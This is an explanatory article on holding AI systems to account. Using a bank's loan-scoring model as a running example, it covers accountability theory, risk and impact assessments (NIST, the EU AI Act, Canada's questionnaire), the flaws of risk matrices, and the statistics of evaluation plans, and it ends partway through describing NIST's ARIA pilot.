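# Holding AI systems to account: risk assessment, evaluation plans, interpretable models and audit trails

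## What accountability asks of an AI system

Algorithmic accountability is the law, management practice and research that aims to make organisations answer for decisions they make with the help of AI. It covers what an organisation does before using a system, such as assessing risks and running tests, and what it does later, such as explaining an output or giving records to an investigator. Researchers and regulators developed most of these tools over the past decade, largely by adapting older ones from accounting, environmental law and aviation.

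Suppose a bank receives 50,000 applications a year for personal loans. A model uses each applicant's income, debt and missed payments to calculate a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and the bank lends to people who score above a cutoff. An applicant who scores below it asks why the bank refused her, whether the refusal was right, and who is responsible for it.

A bank employee may be able to tell a loan applicant that she was refused because she missed two payments last year, yet have no idea whether missed payments deserve so much weight. Even the bank will find it hard to tell whether the refusal was right, because it never sees whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Those who might be responsible for the decision include the employee, the manager who chose the cutoff and the company that sold the bank its model, and examining the calculation won't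 show which of them should answer for it.

### Actor and forum

The dominant definition of accountability in writing on algorithms came from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who had the European Union in mind. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. For the bank, it might be the financial supervisor or its own board.

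A bank that publishes a page about its responsible use of AI has not yet given an account, because it chose what to put there and no one in particular can question it. Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of a sanction because that possibility, even if no one acts on it, separates being held to account from merely passing on information. He prefers the looser word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

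Bovens rejects the common use of "transparency" as a synonym for accountability. If the bank published its whole formula, including the cutoff, the applicant could recompute her score and confirm that it was too low. But nobody would have to justify the weight on missed payments or have the power to change it. Accountability requires openness because a forum needs information to ask questions, but information can be public without any forum examining it. Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, makes a related complaint that the debate over algorithms has focused on their opacity and so relied on too narrow an idea of accountability.

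The refused applicant has no guaranteed place in Bovens's scheme, so the bank could satisfy its supervisor completely without involving her. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party alongside actor and forum, with courts often arbitrating between them. Others would include the people harmed, or their representatives, in the forum itself. This choice affects whether the bank owes its documents to the supervisor alone or owes something to her as well.

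Maranke Wieringa applied the scheme to algorithms in a 2020 literature review. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that Wieringa describes algorithmic accountability as "a networked account for a socio-technical algorithmic system", which follows the system through the stages of its life. "Socio-technical" means that the account must also cover the people and procedures around the software. "Networked" means that several actors owe explanations, and this is where accountability starts to become difficult for AI.

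### Why AI strains the relationship

If an analyst writes a scoring rule by hand, a forum can ask the analyst why a missed payment lowers a score by so many points. When a company trains a model, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit the records of past loans. People chose the records, the procedure and the measure of fit, but nobody chose the resulting rule. If the model has three inputs and a simple formula, a person can still read the rule from the formula. With a large model this is often impossible. The European Commission, in its overview page *AI Act*, gives this as a reason for having the law, because if no one can find out why a system produced an output, it is hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged.

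The rule is also statistical, which gives its developers an excuse for errors. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how software makers dismissed faults as "bugs", an unavoidable hazard of programming. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, argues that machine learning makes this excuse more plausible. Its hypothetical example is a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can describe any single misdiagnosis as one of the errors they predicted. A loan model with that accuracy would misjudge 3,000 of the bank's 50,000 applicants every year, and each of them could get the same reply. The reply would be true, but it wouldn't show whether a particular error came from chance or from carelessness, such as using poor data or failing to notice that the applicants had changed since training.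 Staff can also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting, and the seller can disclaim liability in the licence.

Accountability also faces the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them is obviously to blame for it. Suppose a software company developed the bank's model. Under European law, the company is then the *provider* and the bank the *deployer*. One team at the company picked the loan records, another picked the type of model, and a third ran the training many times and kept the version with the best average accuracy. The company may have started from components that another firm built for general use. The bank chose the cutoff. If the model now turns away too many young applicants, the fault could lie in the records, in the decision to judge the model by its average accuracy, in the cutoff, or in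 a combination of choices that seemed harmless to everyone involved.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to commercial secrecy, which probably keeps suppliers' knowledge of risks from reaching the user. Other risks arise only when components interact, so no supplier could have warned of them. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while still holding the user responsible. That sounds fair, but it requires a forum to establish all four things about companies it may never have heard of.

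*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 developers of large models and uses more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. The network includes investors and chip makers but leaves out private deals, so its size doesn't show how many organisations contribute to a single loan decision. Still, a regulator who wanted to trace a harm upstream would have to do so within this network. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through borrowed components as a technical problem that people can solve.

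The system and the conditions it operates in also change. The provider may ship an update, the bank may retrain the model on newer loans, or a recession may change who applies. Forums mostly ask their questions late. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes accountability as basically retrospective, even where a forum monitors the actor along the way. If the bank refuses an applicant in March and she complains in October, it may have replaced the model by then. Unless someone kept the March version and her inputs, nobody can explain why the bank refused her.

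### What each tool contributes

A *risk assessment* is a structured judgement of what harm a system could do, how likely and severe that harm is, and what the organisation will do about it. Before using the model, the bank writes down that the model might refuse young applicants too often, or treat a single late bill as seriously as repeated defaults. An assessment that focuses on the people and rights a system affects is usually called an *impact assessment*. Once the bank has named a danger in either document, it cannot later claim that no one could have foreseen it.

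So far this is only opinion. An *evaluation plan* makes it possible to prove that opinion wrong. The plan specifies in advance what the bank will test, how, on which applicants, and which results would count as failure. The order matters because a bank that looks at the results first can nearly always find a standard it has met.

Interpretability lets the bank give reasons for its model's outputs. The bank can use an *interpretable model*, whose whole calculation a person can follow, or it can keep a *black-box model*, whose calculation is secret or too complex to follow, and use a second method to explain its outputs afterwards. But that explanation can be persuasive even if it doesn't match what the model computed.

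An *audit trail* records, in chronological order, which version of the model scored the application, what inputs and cutoff were used, and who approved the last change. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues, in Bovens's terms, that any record-keeping can support accountability if the records help someone give an account to a forum. Deciding how much to record is harder. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal called reviewability, under which an organisation records suitable information about the whole decision-making process, including the human steps. The bank's records would then begin with the meeting at which someone decided to use a model to score loans.

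None of these tools does much alone. An explanation is of no use if the model has changed since it was written, and even a perfect log doesn't give a supervisor a standard for judging the bank. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, breaks accountability down into establishing facts and assigning responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and having the capacity to sanction. The audit trail helps with the facts, and the risk assessment and evaluation plan help with the standards. The capacity to sanction has to come from the forum, not from documents the bank writes about itself. A forum may do its part through an *audit*, an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria.

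### Where the tools came from

Accountability grew out of bookkeeping. Bovens, drawing on Melvin Dubnick's historical work, traces it to England after the Norman conquest, when William I in 1085 required property holders to give a count of their possessions. By the early twelfth century the crown ran centralised audits and heard accounts twice a year. The relationship has since reversed, and authorities now answer to citizens. In a modern financial audit, someone other than the bookkeeper still checks the books against agreed rules.

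The idea of documenting an AI system's possible harms in advance comes from environmental impact assessment. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead. The flight recorder, which the Australian scientist David Warren proposed in the 1950s, contributed the idea of a record that survives an accident so that investigators can read it.

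Older accountability tools were adapted to algorithms within a few years. In 2016 the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to assess the impact of risky uses of personal data. In 2017 the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on the flight recorder. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies in 2018, and Canada's federal government made such assessments compulsory for many of its own automated decisions in 2019. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a procedure for companies to audit the AI systems they build. The institutions that support the older tools developed more slowly for AI. A flight recorder is useful because accident investigators have the right to open it, and in 2020 few AI systems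 had an investigator with a comparable right.

### The NIST framework and the EU AI Act

Organisations that want to know what all this requires of them tend to reach for one of two texts. The American one is voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent 18 months on it with more than 240 organisations, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is now under revision. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), its central part, sorts the work into four functions:

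- *Govern* runs through all the rest. The organisation settles who is responsible for what, and its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk.
- *Map* establishes the setting: what the system is for, whom it could affect, and the likelihood and size of each effect. The bank should then know enough to decide whether to build the model at all.
- *Measure* covers testing, before use and regularly afterwards. It includes explaining the model, and also writing down which risks the organisation cannot measure.
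- *Manage* means acting on the findings, for instance by recalibrating the model, limiting the harm or withdrawing the system.

NIST says its framework is not a checklist, and users may adopt only the parts that suit them. The framework alone does not create accountability by Bovens's test, because it gives the bank no forum to answer to and imposes no consequences. It can still help a bank prepare to answer questions from another body.

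The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring. The next is *high-risk systems*, which carry the Act's heavier duties, followed by limited-risk systems and then the great majority, which pose little or no risk. The European Commission names credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use, so the Act clearly covers the bank's model.

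The heavier duties in the European Union's AI Act do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before the deadline. It cites delays in the technical standards that companies would follow and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them. It distinguishes stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit, from AI inside products that have their own safety law, such as medical devices.

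| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

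The law firm White & Case advises businesses that the extension gives them more time but does not materially reduce the work (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

For some systems the wait could be much longer. If the bank puts its model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if the model's design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) If the bank retrains the model every quarter on new loans, keeping the same three inputs and the same kind of formula, the model's results for applicants will keep changing, but the bank and its supervisor could easily disagree about whether its design has changed.

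## How a risk assessment is carried out

A risk assessment begins with a description of the system and its purpose. The wording of the purpose affects what counts as a failure. If the bank writes that its model exists to reduce losses from unpaid loans, it loses only some interest when it turns away a reliable applicant, but the same refusal is a failure if the stated purpose is to find everyone who can repay. The description should also state what goes into the model, who acts on the score and how the bank would decide without it. NIST's *Manage*, the agency's guidance on the last of its four functions, calls for organisations to decide whether to go ahead at all, and suggests considering methods that don't use AI. The bank should do this part before it signs a contract with the software company, because it will struggle to take that suggestion seriously afterwards.

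The bank then lists the people whom the model affects. These include applicants, but a refusal also affects the family that needed the car, and a guarantor may have to repay a loan that the bank should never have made. People who never deal with the system are the easiest to forget. In a pilot in San José, California, companies trained software on street images to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. An assessor who considered only drivers and road crews would have missed the people living in those vehicles. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, from the New York research institute Data & Society, describes how the institute worked with the city's privacy office on an assessment process that would let community organisations respond to the pilot and influence its scope.

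For each group, the assessor writes down what could go wrong, including harms that could occur when the model works as designed. The assessor might write, for example, that the model counts one late bill as heavily as repeated defaults and therefore turns away people who would have repaid. This description includes a cause, a group of people and a loss, and the bank can try to estimate how often it happens. An entry such as "the model may be biased" is too vague to test or to assign to anyone.

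### Expected loss

Risk, as NIST defines it, combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected loss = probability × severity

Suppose the bank thinks that the late-bill problem will hit 0.8% of applicants, and that each of them will pay €500 more for a loan elsewhere. The expected loss is 0.008 × €500, or €4 per application. Over 50,000 applications it comes to €200,000 a year. The table adds two other harms, also with invented figures. (The last column belongs to the risk matrix described below.)

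| Harm | People a year | Loss per person | Expected loss a year | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error in the credit record leads to a refusal | 100 (0.2%) | €200 | €20,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| The model counts one late bill like repeated defaults | 400 (0.8%) | €500 | €200,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| The bank lends to someone who cannot repay | 45 (0.09%) | €9,000 | €405,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

These losses fall on the applicants. A bank that counted only its own losses would produce a different list, with almost no wrongful refusals on it.

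A real bank would have decent evidence for some of these figures and very little for others. It can count corrected credit records and borrowers in arrears, but not the reliable applicants it turned away. The bank might therefore enter a range for the late-bill problem. If the true share is between 0.2% and 2%, the expected loss is between €50,000 and €500,000, which makes the share the number the bank most needs to test.

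Expected loss also doesn't show who bears the harm. If all 400 people in the second row were under 25, the total would still be €200,000, but the bank might be breaking discrimination law. Some harms, such as having one's debts revealed to an employer, have no obvious price. The assessor has to record who is affected and any such harms separately from the expected loss.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid estimates and place each harm in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. In a five-by-five matrix, each side has bands numbered 1 to 5, and people usually multiply the two numbers to get a score. Suppose the bank's likelihood band 3 covers harms that reach 0.1% to 1% of applicants, its severity band 3 covers losses of €100 to €1,000, and on both scales each band is ten times the one below it.

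The first two harms in the table then fall in the same cell and score 9, although one costs applicants ten times as much as the other. Two harms in that cell could differ by up to a hundredfold. The third harm scores 8, so the bank would deal with it last, yet its expected loss is about twenty times that of the first.

The band numbers are *ordinal*, which means they show order, like finishing places in a race, but not the distance between bands. Multiplying them treats severity 4 as twice as bad as severity 2, when in this matrix it is a hundred times as bad. Adding the numbers would be better, because the scale is built on factors of ten, but the third harm would then only tie with the other two (2 + 4 and 3 + 3), and the first two would still have the same score.

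The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. When frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is often the case, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than picking at random. A matrix may still help people in a meeting agree on what to discuss first, provided that the bank keeps the estimates behind each cell and uses those to decide where to spend money.

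### Safeguards and what remains

NIST says an organisation can respond to a risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The bank could mitigate the late-bill problem by having an employee reread every application that failed because of a single late payment. It could avoid the problem by removing small late bills from the model. Transferring the risk is trickier, because insurance or a clause in the supplier's contract may protect the bank from a claim without helping the applicant.

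Suppose the employee rescues 300 of the 400 applicants. The *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains after the safeguard, is 100 people at €500 each, or €50,000. But if the employee also approves five people who cannot repay, at €9,000 each, the safeguard adds €45,000 of harm to another row of the table. The safeguard is still worth having, but it reduces total harm by €105,000 rather than €150,000.

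The bank has to judge whether a loss of €50,000 is acceptable, though other people will bear it. It can at least set its limit before it sees the estimate. NIST also wants organisations to document residual risks for those who buy or use the system, so the software company should tell the bank which errors remain in the model.

Finally, the assessment needs an owner and a review date. The owner should be a named person with the authority to suspend the model, since a committee that can only make recommendations will probably not act until its next meeting. The bank should also reopen the assessment before the review date if it retrains the model or moves the cutoff, or if a recession changes who applies.

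### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has turned these steps into a scored questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Federal departments must complete it at the start of design and again before launch, and publish the final result. The tool does not cover private banks, so this example assumes that a federal department runs the same loan programme. The scores in the last column are invented.

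| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 9 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 35 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The mitigation questions carry up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80% of them, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score, and otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines one of four impact levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches duties to each level, and in its 2023 text they included these:

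| Level | Score | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | The system | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | The system | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | Only a human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Only a human | Treasury Board |

Other duties also become stricter at higher levels. At Level I the department can publish a general explanation of common results, while at the highest levels it must give each person it refuses an individual explanation. Level II requires a review by at least one qualified expert, and Level IV by two. Some duties apply at every level, such as testing for unintended bias and telling people how to challenge a decision.

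With 90 points, the loan system scores 53% and lands in Level III. If the department earns 61 mitigation points, 79% of the maximum, the score stays the same. If it earns 62, it passes the threshold and the tool takes off 13.5 points, which lowers the score to 45% and moves the system to Level II. A human then no longer has to make the final decision on a loan, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system. Any scheme with levels has cutoffs like this, but this one is awkward because a department can cross it by documenting its procedures better, without making the model any less likely to wrongly refuse someone a loan.

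The weights are also strange, because questions about data can contribute more points than questions about the effects on people and the environment. A system with the maximum score for impact and no points anywhere else would reach 31%, which is "moderate". No real system would score like that, but severe harm can be diluted when its points are added to those for data. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on an older version of the form, cover a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefit. The data questions contributed 18 of the model's 30 points. Connecting to other IT systems added four points, as many as the ratings of its effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances combined.

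The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This instruction is hard to defend, because a department that has never examined how long the harm from a wrong refusal lasts will appear safer than one that has found it lasts for years.

### Articles 9 and 27 of the EU AI Act

For high-risk AI systems, the EU AI Act divides risk assessment between the provider and the deployer. Article 9, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Once the AI system is in use, the provider must revisit those estimates using data from that use.

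Under the article, the provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot remove, and give deployers the information and training they need. It must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, but the Act gives no figure for "acceptable". The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. For example, the company can't choose the bank's cutoff, but it can warn the bank about a bad choice.

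Article 27 applies to some deployers, and requires them to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first using the system. Most are public bodies or private organisations that provide public services, but the article also names anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank is therefore covered. It must describe:

- the process in which it will use the model
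- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the model is likely to affect
- the specific harms those groups could suffer
- how humans will oversee the model
- what the bank will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The bank may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, and an assessment it has already made under data protection law can meet some of the requirements. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor. Article 27 doesn't require the bank to publish the results, show them to the refused applicant or consult applicants beforehand. It also doesn't require the bank to estimate how likely each harm is, so a bank could comply by listing harms without knowing which are common.

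The Dutch interior ministry commissioned one such assessment in 2021. Government bodies applied it to 15 of their algorithms in 2023 and 2024, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities at Utrecht University, which developed it.

### Whether assessments find real harms

There is little evidence on how risk assessments are carried out. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) gave 38 university students one of three impact assessment forms, from the Canadian government, the US federal CIO Council or Microsoft. Working in teams of three or four, the students played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of users. They assessed an imaginary product, a realistic video chatbot intended either for general use or for conducting job interviews, and answered a questionnaire before and after the assessment.

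Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and of the 19 students whose rating moved, 15 became more concerned. Some also raised harms nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses among people who would never use the product. The study had no control group that discussed the product for the same time without the forms, so it can't separate the effect of the forms from that of 80 minutes of conversation. Because the products didn't exist, nobody could check whether the harms were real.

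Five students named stereotyping as a top concern only after the exercise, and all five had used the Microsoft form, which has a prompt about it. Several who had used the American form began to worry about children, and only that form has a question about them. A questionnaire can evidently direct people's attention to a harm, so they may overlook harms that its designers left out.

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argued that an "impact" is a construct that stands in for harm, and that the people who design an assessment decide what counts as an impact. They may well choose what is easy to measure. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) therefore treats impact as one component of an assessment and "harms and redress" as another. The bank can compute one impact, the difference in approval rates between age groups, in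 an afternoon. The harm might be that a young woman couldn't buy the car she needed for a job, which the bank's data wouldn't show.

In Canada, the official risk assessment of a visitor visa system differed greatly from applicants' accounts of applying. Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the immigration department's published assessment of the system, which sorts applications, with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums. The department rated the system as Level II and its effects on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system can approve an applicant's eligibility but leaves all refusals to officers. On the forums, applicants tried to work out what a vague refusal letter meant, or whether a decision would arrive in time. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and didn't know whether to apply again at once or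 wait a year.

The posts point to a plausible harm, months of uncertainty, that an assessment focused on wrongful refusals is likely to miss. Das and colleagues point out that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer, so the form left the department little room to discuss this harm. The posts cannot prove the assessment wrong, because only about 5% of them belonged to the topics specific to visitor visas, people who post on such forums aren't typical applicants, and nothing links any particular delay or refusal to the sorting system.

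More space for written answers doesn't guarantee more thought, however. When Employment and Social Development Canada assessed the benefits model, it had to explain why the effects on people's rights would be small. It answered with a paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, and repeated that paragraph under five other questions, including the one on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. The department also stated that its algorithm, a random forest that combines the results of many decision trees, would not be difficult to interpret or explain, but later stated that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions. Critics who call impact assessment a ritual mean cases like this, where every box is filled in but the answers about rights contain no reasoning about rights.

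### When the assessed party writes the assessment

In both Canadian cases, the department that wanted the system also wrote the assessment. The EU AI Act has a similar weakness. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) explains that providers demonstrate compliance either through their own internal controls or through an outside body. For credit scoring, the Act prescribes internal control.

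It makes sense for the developer to carry out the assessment, because the developer knows the system best. But *A relationship and not a thing* describes two problems with this. The developer chooses which features and consequences to document. It may also prefer not to know about some of them, because a company can be liable for failing to act on a danger it knew about or could have foreseen. The paper compares this to the tobacco companies, which knew of the health risks of smoking and concealed that they knew. A software company that suspects its model treats young applicants badly has a similar reason not to investigate, unless someone else can force it to. An outside reviewer can help if given access to more than the form.

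The legal scholar Andrew Selbst accepts much of this but still defends the practice. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he gives assessments two aims. The first is to make organisations think about social effects early enough to change the design. The second is to record what they decided and tested so that policymakers can learn from it. Selbst expects companies to adapt the first aim to suit their own interests and satisfy their lawyers, but he thinks even a half-hearted assessment can achieve something.

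The evidence for the first aim is thin. Johnson and Heidari found that students proposed more concrete remedies after completing a form, but students don't have a product to release. The visa case is more suggestive. Expert reviewers recommended that the immigration department experiment with more complex models, including random forests, but the department kept its decision trees because they were easier to explain. The need to explain the system to outsiders apparently influenced this choice, though the department might have made the same choice without any assessment.

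The second aim has better support, because the alternative, the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, leaves out so much. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries and found that they describe the technology but omit much of the human discretion, training and uncertainty involved in using it. The benefits assessment contains far more, even though some of its paragraphs were copied. In it, the department wrote that its model correctly identifies claims with no change in benefits 90% of the time, and that the worst error would be to put someone who is owed more money into that group. The department did not estimate how many people this would happen to, but about 300,000 recalculations arise every year, and because it published the form, a journalist or a member of parliament can now ask for an estimate.

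## How an evaluation plan turns risks into tests

The bank estimated in its risk assessment that the model wrongly refuses between 0.2% and 2% of applicants because of a single late bill. The bank can narrow that range by testing the model, and it sets out how in an evaluation plan written before anyone has seen a result.

An evaluation plan needs a claim that could turn out to be false, such as that the model wrongly refuses less than 1% of all applicants because of late bills. The bank could reconcile a vaguer claim, such as "The model treats late bills fairly", with any result.

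### Constructs and indicators

Nobody can directly observe whether a refused applicant "would have repaid". It is a *construct*, a concept the bank cares about but has to measure indirectly, through an *indicator*. A test has *construct validity* if its indicators track the construct.

The bank needs two indicators. To find out whether the late bill decided the refusal, it can delete the bill from the applicant's file and run the model again, which takes seconds. If the refusal turns into an approval, the bill was decisive. Finding out whether the applicant would have repaid is much harder, because the bank's old records cover only people it approved. It could ask experienced loan officers, but they may have the same bias against late bills as the model. A better indicator is to lend to refused applicants anyway and see who keeps up the payments for a year. That costs money and will hurt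 the borrowers who can't repay. A year of payments is also only a partial test of whether someone would repay a loan that may run for five years.

The plan should also specify the test conditions, such as the model version, the cutoff, the period the applications come from and whether employees can overrule the score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates evaluations of what a system can do from impact evaluations, which treat the system's help as an intervention and measure its effect on people. Running old applications through the model tests what it can do. If employees approve half the people the model refuses over a late bill, the bank will overestimate the harm unless it tests the model and the employees together.

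### How many cases are enough

Suppose the bank draws 2,500 applications at random and finds 30 in which a late bill was decisive. It lends to all 30 people, and 20 of them keep up their payments. The estimated share is 20 out of 2,500, or 0.8%, the same as the bank's earlier guess. But another random sample could easily have contained 14 or 27 such people. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 1.2%, which puts the yearly loss between €120,000 and €310,000. The bank has removed most of its uncertainty, but it still can't tell whether the share is below 1%.

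Other risks call for a test in which the bank hopes to find no failures at all. For example, the software might attach one applicant's missed payments to another applicant's file. If this happens at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance that it passes all 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if it does pass them all, the bank can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate rate above which failure rates can be ruled out at that confidence level. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

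Software that passes all 300 tests could still make nearly 500 mix-ups a year among 50,000 applications. A rule that allows no failures in 300 tests would also reject software with a true mix-up rate of only 0.1% about a quarter of the time. The bank could instead run about 475 tests and allow one failure, which gives the same protection against a 1% rate and would pass software with a 0.1% rate about 92% of the time.

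All this assumes that the tests are independent. If the bank takes 30 files and makes ten slightly different copies of each, it has 300 tests, but the later copies of a file may add little to what it learned from the first. With a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same file, the 300 tests give as much information as about 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 55, independent ones, and a clean run rules out only rates above about 5%. Questions in benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, can overlap in the same way. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical models to estimate how hard each question is and where the variation in scores comes from. NIST, which published the paper, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they are meant to represent,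 which is usually more uncertain.

Comparing groups takes many more cases than most people expect. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 2% of older applicants and 4% of applicants under 25. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test a *power* of 80%, so it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With 0.02 and 0.04, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 people per group. To tell 2% from 3%, the bank would need about 3,800 per group.

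If the bank examines only 300 people in each group, it has about a 30% chance of detecting that the model's error rate is twice as high for young applicants. It will probably find "no statistically significant difference" and may wrongly report this as evidence of fairness. The bank also has to sample the groups separately, because if one applicant in ten is under 25, a random sample of 2,280 applications will contain only about 228 young people.

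### Limits, judges and consequences

The bank should decide what it will do with each possible result while it still doesn't know which one it will get. For the late-bill test, it could use these rules:

| Cases found among 2,500 applications | Conclusion at 95% confidence | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | The share is below 1% | Uses the model |
| 16 to 35 | The share could be on either side of 1% | Has an employee reread late-bill refusals and tests 2,500 more |
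| 36 or more | The share is above 1% | Does not use the model until the provider changes it |

The 20 cases in the example would fall in the middle row. Without these rules, the bank's managers could declare success because 0.8% is less than 1%. The plan must also specify what happens after the extra 2,500 tests, with limits adjusted for the second look at the results. Otherwise, the bank could keep adding cases until it got a result it liked, and it probably would get one eventually.

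One way to hold an organisation to its plan is to have it register the plan before testing, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to include both the measure and the uncertainty of the estimate in their success criteria. A dated record of the plan and who approved it also makes later changes easier to detect.

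Checking whether a loan was repaid takes no judgment, but evaluating many AI outputs does. Suppose the bank adds a chatbot that answers questions about loans, and two employees read its conversations looking for misleading answers. Each flags 5% of the conversations, and they agree on 94%. If they had each flagged 5% at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5%, mostly because both would have flagged nothing. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here, that is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The employees disagree about most of the conversations that at least one of them flagged. The bank should specify in the plan who will resolve such disagreements, preferably someone who doesn't work for the team that built the chatbot.

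### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST tried out a much larger plan on language models in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots, to the pilot, ARIA 0.1 (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Each chatbot took on one or more of three harmless-looking tasks. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, had chosen each task as a proxy for a risk that would be dangerous or impractical to test directly.

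| Scenario | Task | Risk it stands for | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing anything after a chosen episode | Easier access to dangerous information | The chatbot reveals a later plot twist |
| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that suit a person's diet and allergies | Worse performance for some groups of people | It recommends nuts to someone with a nut allergy |
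| Pathfinder | Plan a trip using facts about real places | Confident false statements | It invents a landmark |

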